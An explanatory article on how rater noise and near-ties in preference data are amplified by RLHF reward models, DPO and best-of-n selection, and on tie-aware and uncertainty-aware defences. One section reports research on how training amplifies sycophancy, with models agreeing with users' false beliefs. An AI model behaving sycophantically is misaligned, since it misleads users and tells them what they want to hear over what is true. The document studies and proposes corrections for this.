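# Tie-aware Bradley-Terry models and uncertainty-aware RLHF as defences against amplifying rater noise

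## How raters' choices become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good result but most people can recognise one, such as giving a helpful answer or writing a readable summary. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents, with raters comparing pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. Developers of language models then adopted the method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how about 40 contractors supplied the judgements behind InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, and *Llama 2* (2023) reports a dataset of over a million comparisons.

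When two outputs are so close in quality that a rater can't reliably tell which is better (a near-tie), the rater's choice is partly noise, and training can make that noise a lasting part of the model's behavior. Two families of methods try to prevent this by changing particular steps of the standard procedure.

### One comparison

The procedure starts with a language model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating written examples. Suppose the prompt is "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?" The model picks each next word partly at random, so repeating the prompt yields different outputs. Output A says to harden the wax with ice, scrape it off, and iron the rest into brown paper. Output B gives the same advice as a numbered list. A rater sees both and picks B.

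The dataset now contains one more triple: the prompt $x$, the winning output $y_w$ and the losing output $y_l$. It doesn't record why B won or whether the rater hesitated.

Labellers often rank more than two outputs at once. For InstructGPT they ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, and every possible pair in a ranking became a comparison, giving 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. Labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes as quite high, but this still means that two labellers disagreed more than a quarter of the time.

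### From choices to a score

A pile of winners and losers is not yet something a model can maximise. To get a number for each output, developers assume a simple story about where the choices come from. Each output has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and raters tend to pick the output with the higher reward, with more slips when the two rewards are close. The Bradley-Terry model makes this precise:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

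Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the rater prefers the first output, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, called the reward margin. A margin of 0 gives each output a 50% chance of being preferred, a margin of 1 gives the higher-reward output a 73% chance, and a margin of 3 gives it 95%. As Christiano and colleagues point out, Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

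Nobody observes the hidden rewards, so developers train a neural network, the reward model, to estimate them. They usually take a copy of the language model and replace its last layer, which predicts words, with a small one that outputs a single number. Then they adjust the network so that the choices in the dataset become as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. That is maximum-likelihood estimation, and in practice it means minimising this loss, averaged over the dataset:

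$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The slope of this curve determines how strongly each label pushes the reward model to increase the winner's margin. If the current margin in the winner's favour is $\Delta$, the push has strength $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$. This is about 0.05 if the reward model already scores the winner 3 points higher, 0.5 if it scores the two outputs the same, and about 0.95 if it scores the winner 3 points lower. So the labels that contradict the reward model move it most, whether the model is wrong or the rater made a mistake.

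The loss on a pair behaves differently depending on how many labels the pair gets. If many raters judged the same pair and 60% of them chose B, the loss would be lowest at a margin of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4 in favour of B. With an even split, it would be lowest at zero. But with a single label, the loss keeps falling as the margin widens, so it has no lowest point. The main limits on the margin are then the other pairs that the same network has to fit and the developers' decision to stop training early. Lambert (2026) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers most commonly train for a single pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

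Using one network for all pairs is useful because it lets the reward model score outputs that no rater has seen, but it also lets an accident on one prompt affect others. In the tablecloth example, A and B differ only in layout, so the network can fit the rater's choice only by giving some credit to layout, and that credit may carry over to prompts about tax returns. These effects roughly cancel if other raters break similar near-ties the other way, but not if the raters share a leaning or are too few for chance differences to even out.

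### Training the policy

The reward model now stands in for the raters, and the language model trains against it. In this role the language model is called the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: the probability of producing output $y$ for prompt $x$. Simply maximising the reward would be a mistake, because the reward model is trustworthy only for outputs resembling those it learned from. The usual objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it was before preference training:

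$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own outputs. The KL weight $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

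This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. The objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

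In words: take the reference policy, multiply the probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and rescale. For two outputs the constant drops out, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

So $\beta$ controls how strongly differences in reward affect the policy's behaviour. A reward margin equal to $\beta$ multiplies the odds of the better-scored output by $e$, about 2.7. When $\beta$ is large, the policy stays close to the reference. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring output, so even a small margin can change behaviour greatly.

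The formula defines the optimum for training, but computing it directly would require summing over every possible output to get $Z(x)$. Developers instead approach the optimum by sampling, and three procedures recur in the literature.

Best-of-$n$ selection draws $n$ outputs for a prompt, scores them all with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. It leaves the language model unchanged.

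Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples outputs from the current policy and makes their words more likely if the reward was higher than a second learned network predicted, and less likely if it was lower. It clips the objective so that moving a word's probability far from its old value in a single update brings no extra benefit.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops the second network. Instead, it subtracts the average reward for a group of outputs to the same prompt from each output's reward, then divides the result by the spread of rewards within the group.

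InstructGPT's developers used PPO and applied the KL penalty to each token (a word or piece of a word). Lambert notes that KL penalties have become less common as developers have moved towards training on problems with checkable answers, and that many implementations for reasoning models turn them off entirely. Leaving out the penalty is easier to defend when a program can check whether an answer is right than when the reward is a network's estimate of human preferences.

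### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution also works backwards. If a reward determines an optimal policy, then a policy determines the reward for which it would be optimal. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$ again, but it is the same for both outputs to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between rewards. The term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, which they call direct preference optimisation (DPO):

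$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the earlier reward-model loss, with the reward replaced by $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of an output's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. Training needs only the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. Each step raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, with larger updates for pairs that the policy currently has in the wrong order.

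In theory, DPO and the two-stage route have the same optimum, but with a finite dataset they can produce different policies. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) relay the objection that a separately fitted reward model restrains the policy, and that without it DPO may drift towards always giving the same answer. The single-label problem explains why. When a pair has only one label, a wider margin always fits it better, and in DPO widening the margin directly changes the policy, with no intermediate network to smooth the change.

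### No room for "no difference"

Under Bradley-Terry, the probability that A wins and the probability that B wins add up to one, which leaves no probability for a tie. The model can represent two equally good outputs by giving them equal rewards, but it then predicts that raters will split evenly between them. It doesn't allow for a rater who looks at the two tablecloth answers and says they are the same. Under a forced choice, where the labelling rules require a winner, that rater has to pick one anyway.

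This depends partly on how developers build the form. Lambert shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale from early language-model work, which has no tie because the number of steps is even. The early work then reduced the eight points to a win or loss before training the reward model. Raters for *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing methods that learn from feedback, sometimes saw pairs that differed only in punctuation. They had four options and no tie, with instructions to mark one response in such pairs "slightly better". About 18% of the labels were "slightly better", and the developers counted them as ordinary wins in training.

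*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) deals with the problem by discarding weak preferences. Annotators graded each preference on four levels, the weakest being "marginally better", and only pairs from the top two levels were used for training. This probably removes a good deal of noise, but it also removes the evidence that the outputs in the discarded pairs deserve roughly equal rewards. It also discards a larger share of the data as the model improves. Across the 14 weekly batches of preference data for *Llama 2*, the share of pairs that annotators rated as negligibly different or unsure rose sharply, because the improving model more often produced two good answers.

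*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) observes that human preference datasets rarely let raters say they can't tell which output is better, since a verdict of indifference seems to convey nothing useful about either one. Early work on robotics and Atari suggests that such verdicts can be useful. Christiano and colleagues let raters mark two clips as equally good and counted this as half a win for each, which makes the loss on that pair lowest when the two rewards are equal. They left out pairs that a rater could not compare at all. They report that, in tests with simulated raters, ties gave the reward model significant information as long as they were not too common. They also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, but this corrects for slips on easy pairs; the predicted preference for an evenly matched pair is 50% with or without it.

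Suppose that in 100 near-ties where one output is a numbered list and the other is not, raters happen to pick the list 55 times. Chance could easily produce that split, but the reward that fits it best still gives lists a bonus of about 0.2, and policy training then reinforces lists wherever that bonus applies. One proposed defence lets raters declare a tie and gives ties their own probability in the preference model. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applies this idea to DPO. The other defence estimates the reward model's uncertainty about each output and makes the policy more conservative where that uncertainty is high.

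## Near-indistinguishable outputs and the kinds of rater noise

Whether two outputs form a near-tie depends on the rater as well as the outputs. A chemist may see at once that one of two explanations of a reaction is wrong, while a layperson finds both equally convincing. Each rater has a discrimination threshold, which is the smallest difference in quality they can reliably detect in the time available. A near-tie is a pair whose difference in quality falls below that threshold.

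Researchers who study taste and hearing measure such thresholds directly. In a triangle test, a person gets three samples, two of them identical, and picks the odd one out. Someone who perceives no difference will still be right a third of the time. Jepsen and Jensen (2026), in *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, gave this test to 92 volunteers, using noisy speech recordings that four AI systems had cleaned up. Listeners found the odd one out in about 70% of trials, but the rate for individual recordings ranged from 34%, about chance, to 100%. In a separate task, the same listeners heard two versions and said which they would prefer for everyday listening, with "no preference" as an option. They stated a preference in 68% of trials.

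The two figures are similar, but the 70% includes lucky guesses. If listeners guessed at random whenever they heard no difference, they heard one in about 55% of trials. So listeners probably stated some preferences between recordings they couldn't tell apart. The estimate is rough, since finding the odd sample among three may be harder than comparing two.

### What a tie label can mean

A rater who marks a tie may mean that the outputs are equally good, that they are equally bad, that she can't tell which is better, or that each is better in a different respect. Only some of these meanings justify giving the two outputs the same reward.

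When a rater marks two outputs "equally good", the reward margin between them should be zero. The same should hold for "equally bad", because Bradley-Terry uses only the margin, but raters often use that label to reject two outputs of unequal quality. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) treats a "both are bad" vote as a judgement that even the better answer falls below a minimum standard. One answer may fall just short of that standard and the other far short, so the vote is weak evidence that they are equal.

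Raters' standards also change over time. Chen and colleagues studied about 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of about 17%. The extra votes replaced wins and losses, while the share of ties stayed flat. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the remaining wins also showed no trend. A developer who merged "tie" and "both are bad" into one tie label would therefore see ties become more common even though the outputs had not become more alike.

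A "can't tell" label reflects the limits of the rater's knowledge. For example, someone who doesn't program may see no difference between two scripts, one of which crashes. A better-informed rater would know which script is better, so the label is a poor reason to train the reward model towards a margin of zero.

When each output is better in a different respect, a rater may see the difference clearly but still feel torn. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish this conflict from indifference. They illustrate indifference with a choice between saving an old sandwich or a plastic bag from a runaway trolley, and conflict with a choice between saving your mother or 1,000 other people. They also re-examined 20 interviews in which people discussed who should receive a donated kidney, and found signs of indecision, such as hedging or arguing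 back and forth, in 18 of them. Allocating kidneys is harder than judging answers to everyday prompts, so that rate won't carry over, but milder conflicts are easy to imagine there too, such as between an accurate but curt answer and a kind but vague one.

### How common near-ties and disagreements are

Raters often declare a draw when they have the option. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that roughly 30–40% of votes were draws in each of three Chatbot Arena datasets, which covered text chat, web search and questions about images. Draws were about 1.37 times as likely on the prompts that GPT-4.1 rated easiest, and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' overall ratings made almost no difference to how likely a draw was. Not updating the ratings after draws improved predictions of later votes by 0.5–3%, depending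 on the rating system.

They conclude that a draw mostly reflects the prompt and is poor evidence that two models are equally capable. This matters less for a reward model, which scores outputs one prompt at a time. If a strong and a weak model both name the capital of France correctly, the draw is useless for ranking the models, but the two outputs still deserve about the same reward.

Forced-choice datasets don't record ties, so researchers have to infer which pairs were nearly tied. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives some likely examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. In one, a user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. The preferred output is "What kind of running are you interested in?", the rejected one is "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?", and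 the estimated margin between them is 0.0027. In another, a user asks about the meaning and themes of *Oliver Twist*. The preferred output lists themes such as the evils of London, the rejected one rambles about poverty and wanting a good life for one's children, and the estimated margin is 0.0.

These margins are averages of estimates from ten reward models that another team had trained on HH-RLHF, not human ratings. An average near zero looks right for the running question but doubtful for *Oliver Twist*, since many readers would prefer the output that sticks to the book. The ten estimates for the *Oliver Twist* pair have a standard deviation of 0.36, so individual models often favoured one output or the other, and their disagreements cancelled out. The pair is therefore clear evidence of uncertainty among reward models but much weaker evidence of indifference among people. Liu and colleagues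 also say that many pairs in the dataset have margins near zero, but the range they report, −0.6 to 2.94 for 83.6% of pairs, is too wide to show how many.

The human benchmark for agreement between raters is the 72.6% reported for InstructGPT's labellers. In *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025), an AI rater agreed with people at a similar rate. *SEAL* tested an open reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF, which scored the human's choice below the rejected output in 26% of pairs. It also used the April 2024 version of GPT-4-turbo to judge the helpfulness and harmlessness of every output. GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched that label both before and after training on the dataset, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model contradicted the label both times. Two mixed groups fall in between, and weighting all four by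 size gives roughly 70%. GPT-4-turbo is now an old model, and newer AI raters may agree with people more or less often.

Revel and colleagues selected this group of pairs because the reward model disagreed with the human labels. If GPT-4-turbo shares some of the reward model's preferences, it would disagree with most of these labels even if the raters had chosen at random. The 34% therefore doesn't prove that the raters got those pairs wrong, even though an independent judge would agree with random labels half the time. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to noisy entries in the dataset.

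### What each kind of noise does to the reward

An agreement rate combines kinds of noise that affect training very differently. In the earlier example of near-ties between a numbered list and a paragraph, suppose each label is equally likely to favour either one. Any fitted bonus for lists is then spurious, and it shrinks as data accumulate. With $n$ labels, its standard error around zero is about $2/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.2 for 100 labels and 0.02 for 10,000.

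That holds for any one feature, but a reward model can respond to thousands of them. If 1,000 irrelevant features each appeared in a separate set of 100 near-ties, around 50 would pick up a bonus or penalty of about 0.4 or more by chance. A large dataset makes coin-flip noise harmless for common features such as lists, but helps much less with rare ones.

Now suppose that one rater in ten always picks the list when the outputs are otherwise equal, and the rest flip coins. With this systematic tie-breaking, lists win 55% of the time, and the fitted bonus settles at 0.2 however many labels the developers buy. With 10,000 labels the bonus is ten standard errors from zero, which is strong statistical evidence for rewarding a feature that doesn't make outputs better. Lambert describes several biases that could break ties this way, including preferences for longer outputs, certain formatting, and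 whichever output has the better opening. Raters may also share subtler preferences, such as one for typical phrasing.

Raters also make plain mistakes, where they could have seen which output was better but misread it or clicked the wrong button. If these mistakes reverse 10% of labels at random, an output with a true margin of 3 wins 86% of its comparisons instead of 95%, and the fitted margin converges to 1.8. More labels don't correct this, and the fitted margin can't exceed about 2.2, however much better the output is. Random mistakes therefore shrink differences in reward, but they leave evenly matched pairs at 50%, so they don't create a preference for lists or anything else. Mistakes that favour a feature are more harmful. If raters rarely check facts, they will keep choosing confident false answers over hesitant true ones, and the reward model will learn to score confident answers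 higher.

Liu and colleagues show that when raters choose at random between two outputs that are close but not exactly equal in quality, a Bradley-Terry fit understates the true margin even with unlimited data.

### Forcing an undecided person to choose

Real raters don't record which kind of noise is behind a label, so Flanigan and Si used simulated people whose true preferences they knew. Each decision involved five candidates for a scarce good such as a kidney, and each candidate had five features scored from 0 to 1. The simulated person gave feature $j$ a weight $w_j$, and the weights summed to one. Flanigan and Si drew 40 sets of weights from a distribution that usually puts most of the weight on one or two features. A learning algorithm then tried to recover the weights by asking which of two candidates should be chosen. It picked each question from 50 random ones, choosing the one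 expected to reduce its uncertainty most, and stopped when its estimate had settled.

If $d_j$ is the difference between the two candidates on feature $j$, then two sums describe the person's state of mind:

$$E = \sum_j w_j\,|d_j| \qquad\qquad S = \sum_j w_j\,d_j$$

$E$ is the total weight of the considerations on both sides, and $S$ is what remains after they offset each other. The person was indifferent if $E$ was below 0.25, and conflicted if $E$ was at least 0.25 but $|S|$ was less than a quarter of $E$. For example, if the person cares equally about age and number of dependents, two candidates who differ by 0.1 on each give $E = 0.1$, so the person is indifferent. If one candidate leads by 0.6 on age and the other leads by 0.5 on dependents, then $E = 0.55$ and $S = 0.05$, so the person is conflicted.

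The algorithm always assumed that answers followed Bradley-Terry. They did on clear questions, but on the others Flanigan and Si compared four rules for answering. Under the benchmark rule, the person still followed Bradley-Terry. Under the 50/50 rule, the person flipped a coin. Under the lexicographic rule, the person went by the most heavily weighted feature that could decide the question alone. Under the self-similarity rule, the person, like the candidates, had a random set of features, and chose the candidate whose features were closer to their own.

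The benchmark rule produced almost no error in the estimated weights, while the other three produced errors of 14–24% of the largest possible error. Lexicographic answers made the algorithm overrate the most important feature in 38 of 40 runs, by 0.13 on average. Self-similar answers pulled the weights towards the person's own features in 35 of 40. The 50/50 rule caused neither distortion, because random answers favour neither the person's top priority nor people like them.

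But labels that favour neither side can still produce inaccurate weights. Some conflicted pairs had a real difference between the candidates. With $E = 0.5$, for example, $S$ could be as large as 0.12. The algorithm assigned the better candidate a 77% chance of winning such a comparison, but the coin gave it 50%. This mismatch is probably one reason the weights were wrong in no consistent direction.

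The noise affected the final choices much less than the weights. Flanigan and Si measured the loss from choosing with the estimated weights, expressed as a share of the gap between the best and worst candidates. Over 300 random decisions, the average loss was 0.5% under the 50/50 rule, 1.1% under the lexicographic rule and 2.6% under self-similarity. On the worst decision they could construct, the losses were 21%, 17% and 39%. The 50/50 rule did more harm than the lexicographic rule there because lexicographic errors at least exaggerate something the person cares about.

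The low averages are less reassuring for a language model in training than for a system that encounters decisions at random, because training pushes the model towards outputs with high estimated rewards, and some of those estimates are mistakenly high.

Flanigan and Si then let the simulated person answer "undecided". With both thresholds raised to 0.4, the error in the weights (at most 2) fell to 0.014 after 100 questions. It was 0.16 when the person had to choose and answered exactly as Bradley-Terry predicts, and 0.34 when the algorithm discarded the undecided answers. An "undecided" shows that the considerations are weak or nearly cancel, which confines the weights to a narrow range, while a win shows only which side is stronger. Asking people to say whether they were indifferent or conflicted added almost nothing. These gains are probably optimistic, because the algorithm could choose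 questions that made the answer useful and the simulated people reported their indecision accurately, whereas a real rater might press the button to save effort.

### Whether to offer "no preference"

Researchers who test food, sound and hearing aids have argued for decades about whether to let raters declare a tie. The international standards organisation ISO (1983) called forced choice the only technique based on statistical principles, and ISO (2005) still defines the paired comparison test as a forced choice. The standards body ASTM allows either format, as long as researchers analyse the two kinds of data differently. Jepsen and Jensen departed from the ISO rule because, they write, a tie option tends to give higher precision. They cite hearing-aid research, including *Paired-Comparison Hearing Aid Preferences* (Punch, Rakerd and Amlani, 2001), in which 15 listeners compared nine sound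 settings in a round-robin tournament.

Amlani (2003) later found that a tie option had no substantial advantage over forced choice. His listeners declared few ties, which suggests that they found the differences easy to hear. This only weakly contradicts the earlier claim, because a tie option can't improve precision when listeners rarely need it. Raters comparing two outputs from the same language model will need it far more often.

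A stronger objection to a tie option is that people avoid it even when they should use it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, gave consumers pairs of potato chips, orange juices and cookies, some of them identical. Most people reported a preference between the identical samples, even though they could choose "no preference". In preliminary results from 100 consumers, Lam, King and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, found that fewer than 30% chose "no preference" in any version of their test. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, call the pattern well established and note that its size can depend on the product. It may be weaker for text, because readers can compare two answers side by side,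 while tasters have to remember one sample as they try the other. Still, raters given a tie button will probably label many near-ties as wins.

Perceptual researchers have ways of detecting false preferences. Christensen and colleagues test the answers for a real pair against the answers for a "placebo" pair of identical samples, so that false preferences don't count as evidence. *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes using placebo pairs to identify people who avoid "no preference", so that researchers can exclude them. Identical pairs wouldn't work for text, because raters would see that they were identical. The method in the hearing-aid study *Detection, Speech Recognition, Loudness, and Preference Outcomes* would transfer better. Listeners judged the same pair twice, in opposite orders, and the researchers recorded "no preference" if a listener's choice changed.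 One repetition catches only half of random choices, because a rater choosing at random will repeat the same choice half the time. It also won't catch a rater who always picks the numbered list, because that rater's answers are consistent.

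## How training turns a small reward margin into a strong habit

Suppose rater noise has left a reward model with a bonus of 0.2 for numbered lists, as in the earlier example where lists won 55 of 100 near-ties. This bonus hardly matters if developers only use the reward model to predict raters' choices, since predicting 55% instead of 50% is a small error. It matters much more once a policy trains against the reward model, because the optimal policy depends exponentially on the reward margin.

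### From rater odds to policy odds

The optimum of KL-penalised training multiplies the odds between two outputs by $\exp(\text{margin}/\beta)$. If the reward model fits the raters exactly, the margin is the logarithm of the raters' odds, so the exponential and the logarithm cancel:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \cdot \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

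Here $p$ is the share of raters who prefer $y_1$. Training raises the raters' odds to the power $1/\beta$. Suppose 55% of raters prefer lists to paragraphs, and the reference policy writes each equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy would write lists 55% of the time. But $\beta$ is often much smaller. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used $\beta = 0.1$ to train policies with DPO, which makes the exponent 10.

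| Raters' split | Reward margin | Odds multiplied by, at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51:49 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| 55:45 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 23,000 |
| 65:35 | 0.62 | 1.9 | 490 | 28 trillion |

A factor of 7.4 turns an even mix of lists and paragraphs into 88% lists, and a factor of 23,000 almost eliminates paragraphs. Even if the reference policy writes lists only 10% of the time, the trained policy writes them 45% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and more than 99.9% of the time at $\beta = 0.02$.

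The KL penalty does little to prevent this. Going from 50% lists to 100% adds at most $\log 2$, or about 0.69, to the KL divergence. At $\beta = 0.1$, this increases the penalty by at most 0.07, while the average reward rises by 0.1. The penalty is severe for outputs that the reference policy almost never produces, but mild for a choice among its common outputs. Near-ties usually involve a choice among common outputs, since both outputs often come from the same model.

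### Leans that arise by chance

Raters can split unevenly even when they have no preference. Twenty tosses of a fair coin split 13 to 7 (the 65:35 split in the table) or more unevenly about 26% of the time. So if 20 raters judged a near-tie by tossing coins, there would be roughly a one in four chance that training at $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of one output by 490 or more.

This overstates the danger for a single pair. Few pairs get 20 labels, and because one network scores every output, chance errors affect how it scores features rather than single pairs. The size of these errors depends on how many near-ties contain the feature.

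A feature found in 10,000 near-ties typically gets a chance bonus of about 0.02, which multiplies its odds by only 1.2 at $\beta = 0.1$. With 20 near-ties, the typical bonus is about 0.45, which multiplies the odds by almost 90. A bonus of that size could turn an unusual sign-off into a habit, raising its frequency from one output in 1,000 under the reference policy to about one in 12.

These figures assume that the reward model has fully fitted its data. After a single pass of training, the bonuses for rare features are probably smaller. DPO offers less protection, because its margins can become extreme on tied pairs.

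### Leans that raters share

Real outputs differ in many ways at once, so a version of the argument that covers whole groups of outputs is useful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives one, using the example of sycophancy, which it defines as agreeing with a false belief the user has expressed.

Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an output shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Because the optimal policy reweights each output by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, the behaviour's frequency under it is the reference average of $g\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Subtracting its frequency under the reference policy leaves a covariance:

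$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when this covariance is positive. If $\beta$ is large, so that training changes the policy only slightly, the right-hand side is approximately $q(1-q)\,\Delta/\beta$. Here $q$ is how often the reference policy shows the behaviour, and $\Delta$ is the average reward of outputs that show it minus the average reward of those that don't. The factor $q(1-q)$ is largest at $q = 0.5$ and close to zero when $q$ is near 0 or 1, so a given $\Delta$ has the most effect when the reference policy shows the behaviour about half the time.

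When $\beta$ is small, comparing the average scores of agreeing outputs and other outputs can wrongly predict whether training makes the policy more sycophantic, because the exponential puts most of the weight on the highest-scoring outputs. A few agreeing outputs with very high scores can make the policy more sycophantic even if agreeing outputs score worse on average.

The gap $\Delta$ comes from comparisons between an agreeing output and a correcting one. If the reward model can fit the raters' preferences exactly, the gap has the same sign as the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing output. The sign therefore depends on how strongly raters prefer agreement as well as how often. Suppose raters favour agreement 55:45 in nine out of ten such pairs and favour the correction 95:5 in the tenth. The average log-odds is about −0.11, so agreement gets the lower reward even though most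 raters prefer it in most pairs.

Shapira and colleagues then checked how often public reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, either as a tentative suggestion or as a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 outputs that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing outputs had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the correcting outputs scored higher on the rest.

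Next they applied best-of-$n$ selection to outputs from an instruction-tuned model. Sycophancy rose with $n$ on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. They had measured the reward gaps on a different model's outputs, so this tested whether the gaps could predict the effect of selection on new outputs. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its starting point, but this is weaker evidence because the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward gap.

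The result concerns systematic preferences. It supports the claim that a biased reward leads to a biased policy, and it would apply equally to a reward bonus that arose by chance, because the derivation takes the reward as given. It doesn't show how often near-ties produce such a bonus.

Shapira and colleagues used the same mathematics to derive a correction, but did not test it in training. Subtracting a suitable penalty from the reward of agreeing outputs keeps sycophancy at its reference level while changing the trained policy as little as possible. If the bonus is uniform, such as 0.2 for every list, the penalty equals the bonus. The correction requires a reliable detector for the behaviour, so developers have to know which habit to look for.

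### Selecting the top score

Best-of-$n$ selection has no $\beta$ to limit the effect of a small reward margin. Suppose the sampled outputs are equally good, but lists get a reward bonus of 0.001. Selection then returns a list whenever the sample contains one. If the reference policy writes lists 30% of the time, best-of-8 selection returns one 94% of the time, whether the bonus is 0.001 or 1.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version, in which the change in a behaviour's frequency is $n\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, U^{n-1})$, where $U$ is the share of reference outputs that score no higher than the given one. Only the ranking of outputs matters, and a bonus of 0.001 will rarely change which one comes first when they differ clearly in quality. Tiny bonuses therefore affect best-of-$n$ selection mainly when outputs are nearly tied.

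Zhang and colleagues traced a formatting preference from the data through to the policy. They began with 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, after removing every pair in which either output contained one of the formats they were studying. They then added a few pairs in which only the preferred output had a list or bold text, and measured how often the resulting reward model scored an output with the format above one without it.

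Without the added pairs, lists won 51% of these comparisons. With 0.14% added data, about 100 pairs, they won 71.5%, and with 0.7%, about 500 pairs, they won 77.5%. Bold text's win rate rose from 57.5% to 61% with 0.14% added data and to 88% with 0.7%. The original pairs contained no bold text, so the initial preference for it presumably came from the language model underneath the reward model. Removing a feature from the preference data therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral reward.

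In practice, 500 noisy labels would probably have a smaller effect than this. The added labels all pointed the same way, whereas raters' labels on near-ties are divided. The rest of the dataset also contained no lists that could have offset them, whereas an ordinary dataset would include thousands of other pairs in which lists sometimes lose.

Zhang and colleagues then used more heavily biased reward models, with 1.4–2.1% added data. Best-of-$n$ selection using the model biased towards both formats, with $n = 256$, raised the share of outputs with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are modest for a choice among 256 samples, probably because most samples also differed in content. Selection using the reward model without added data also raised both shares.

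In the DPO experiments, each training pair consisted of the best and worst of five sampled outputs for a prompt, as scored by the reward model. This pairing also discards the size of the difference, since DPO treats the top output as a full winner even if all five had nearly the same score. Every policy trained this way used more lists and bold text than the model it started from, and the biases added to the reward models influenced which format increased most.

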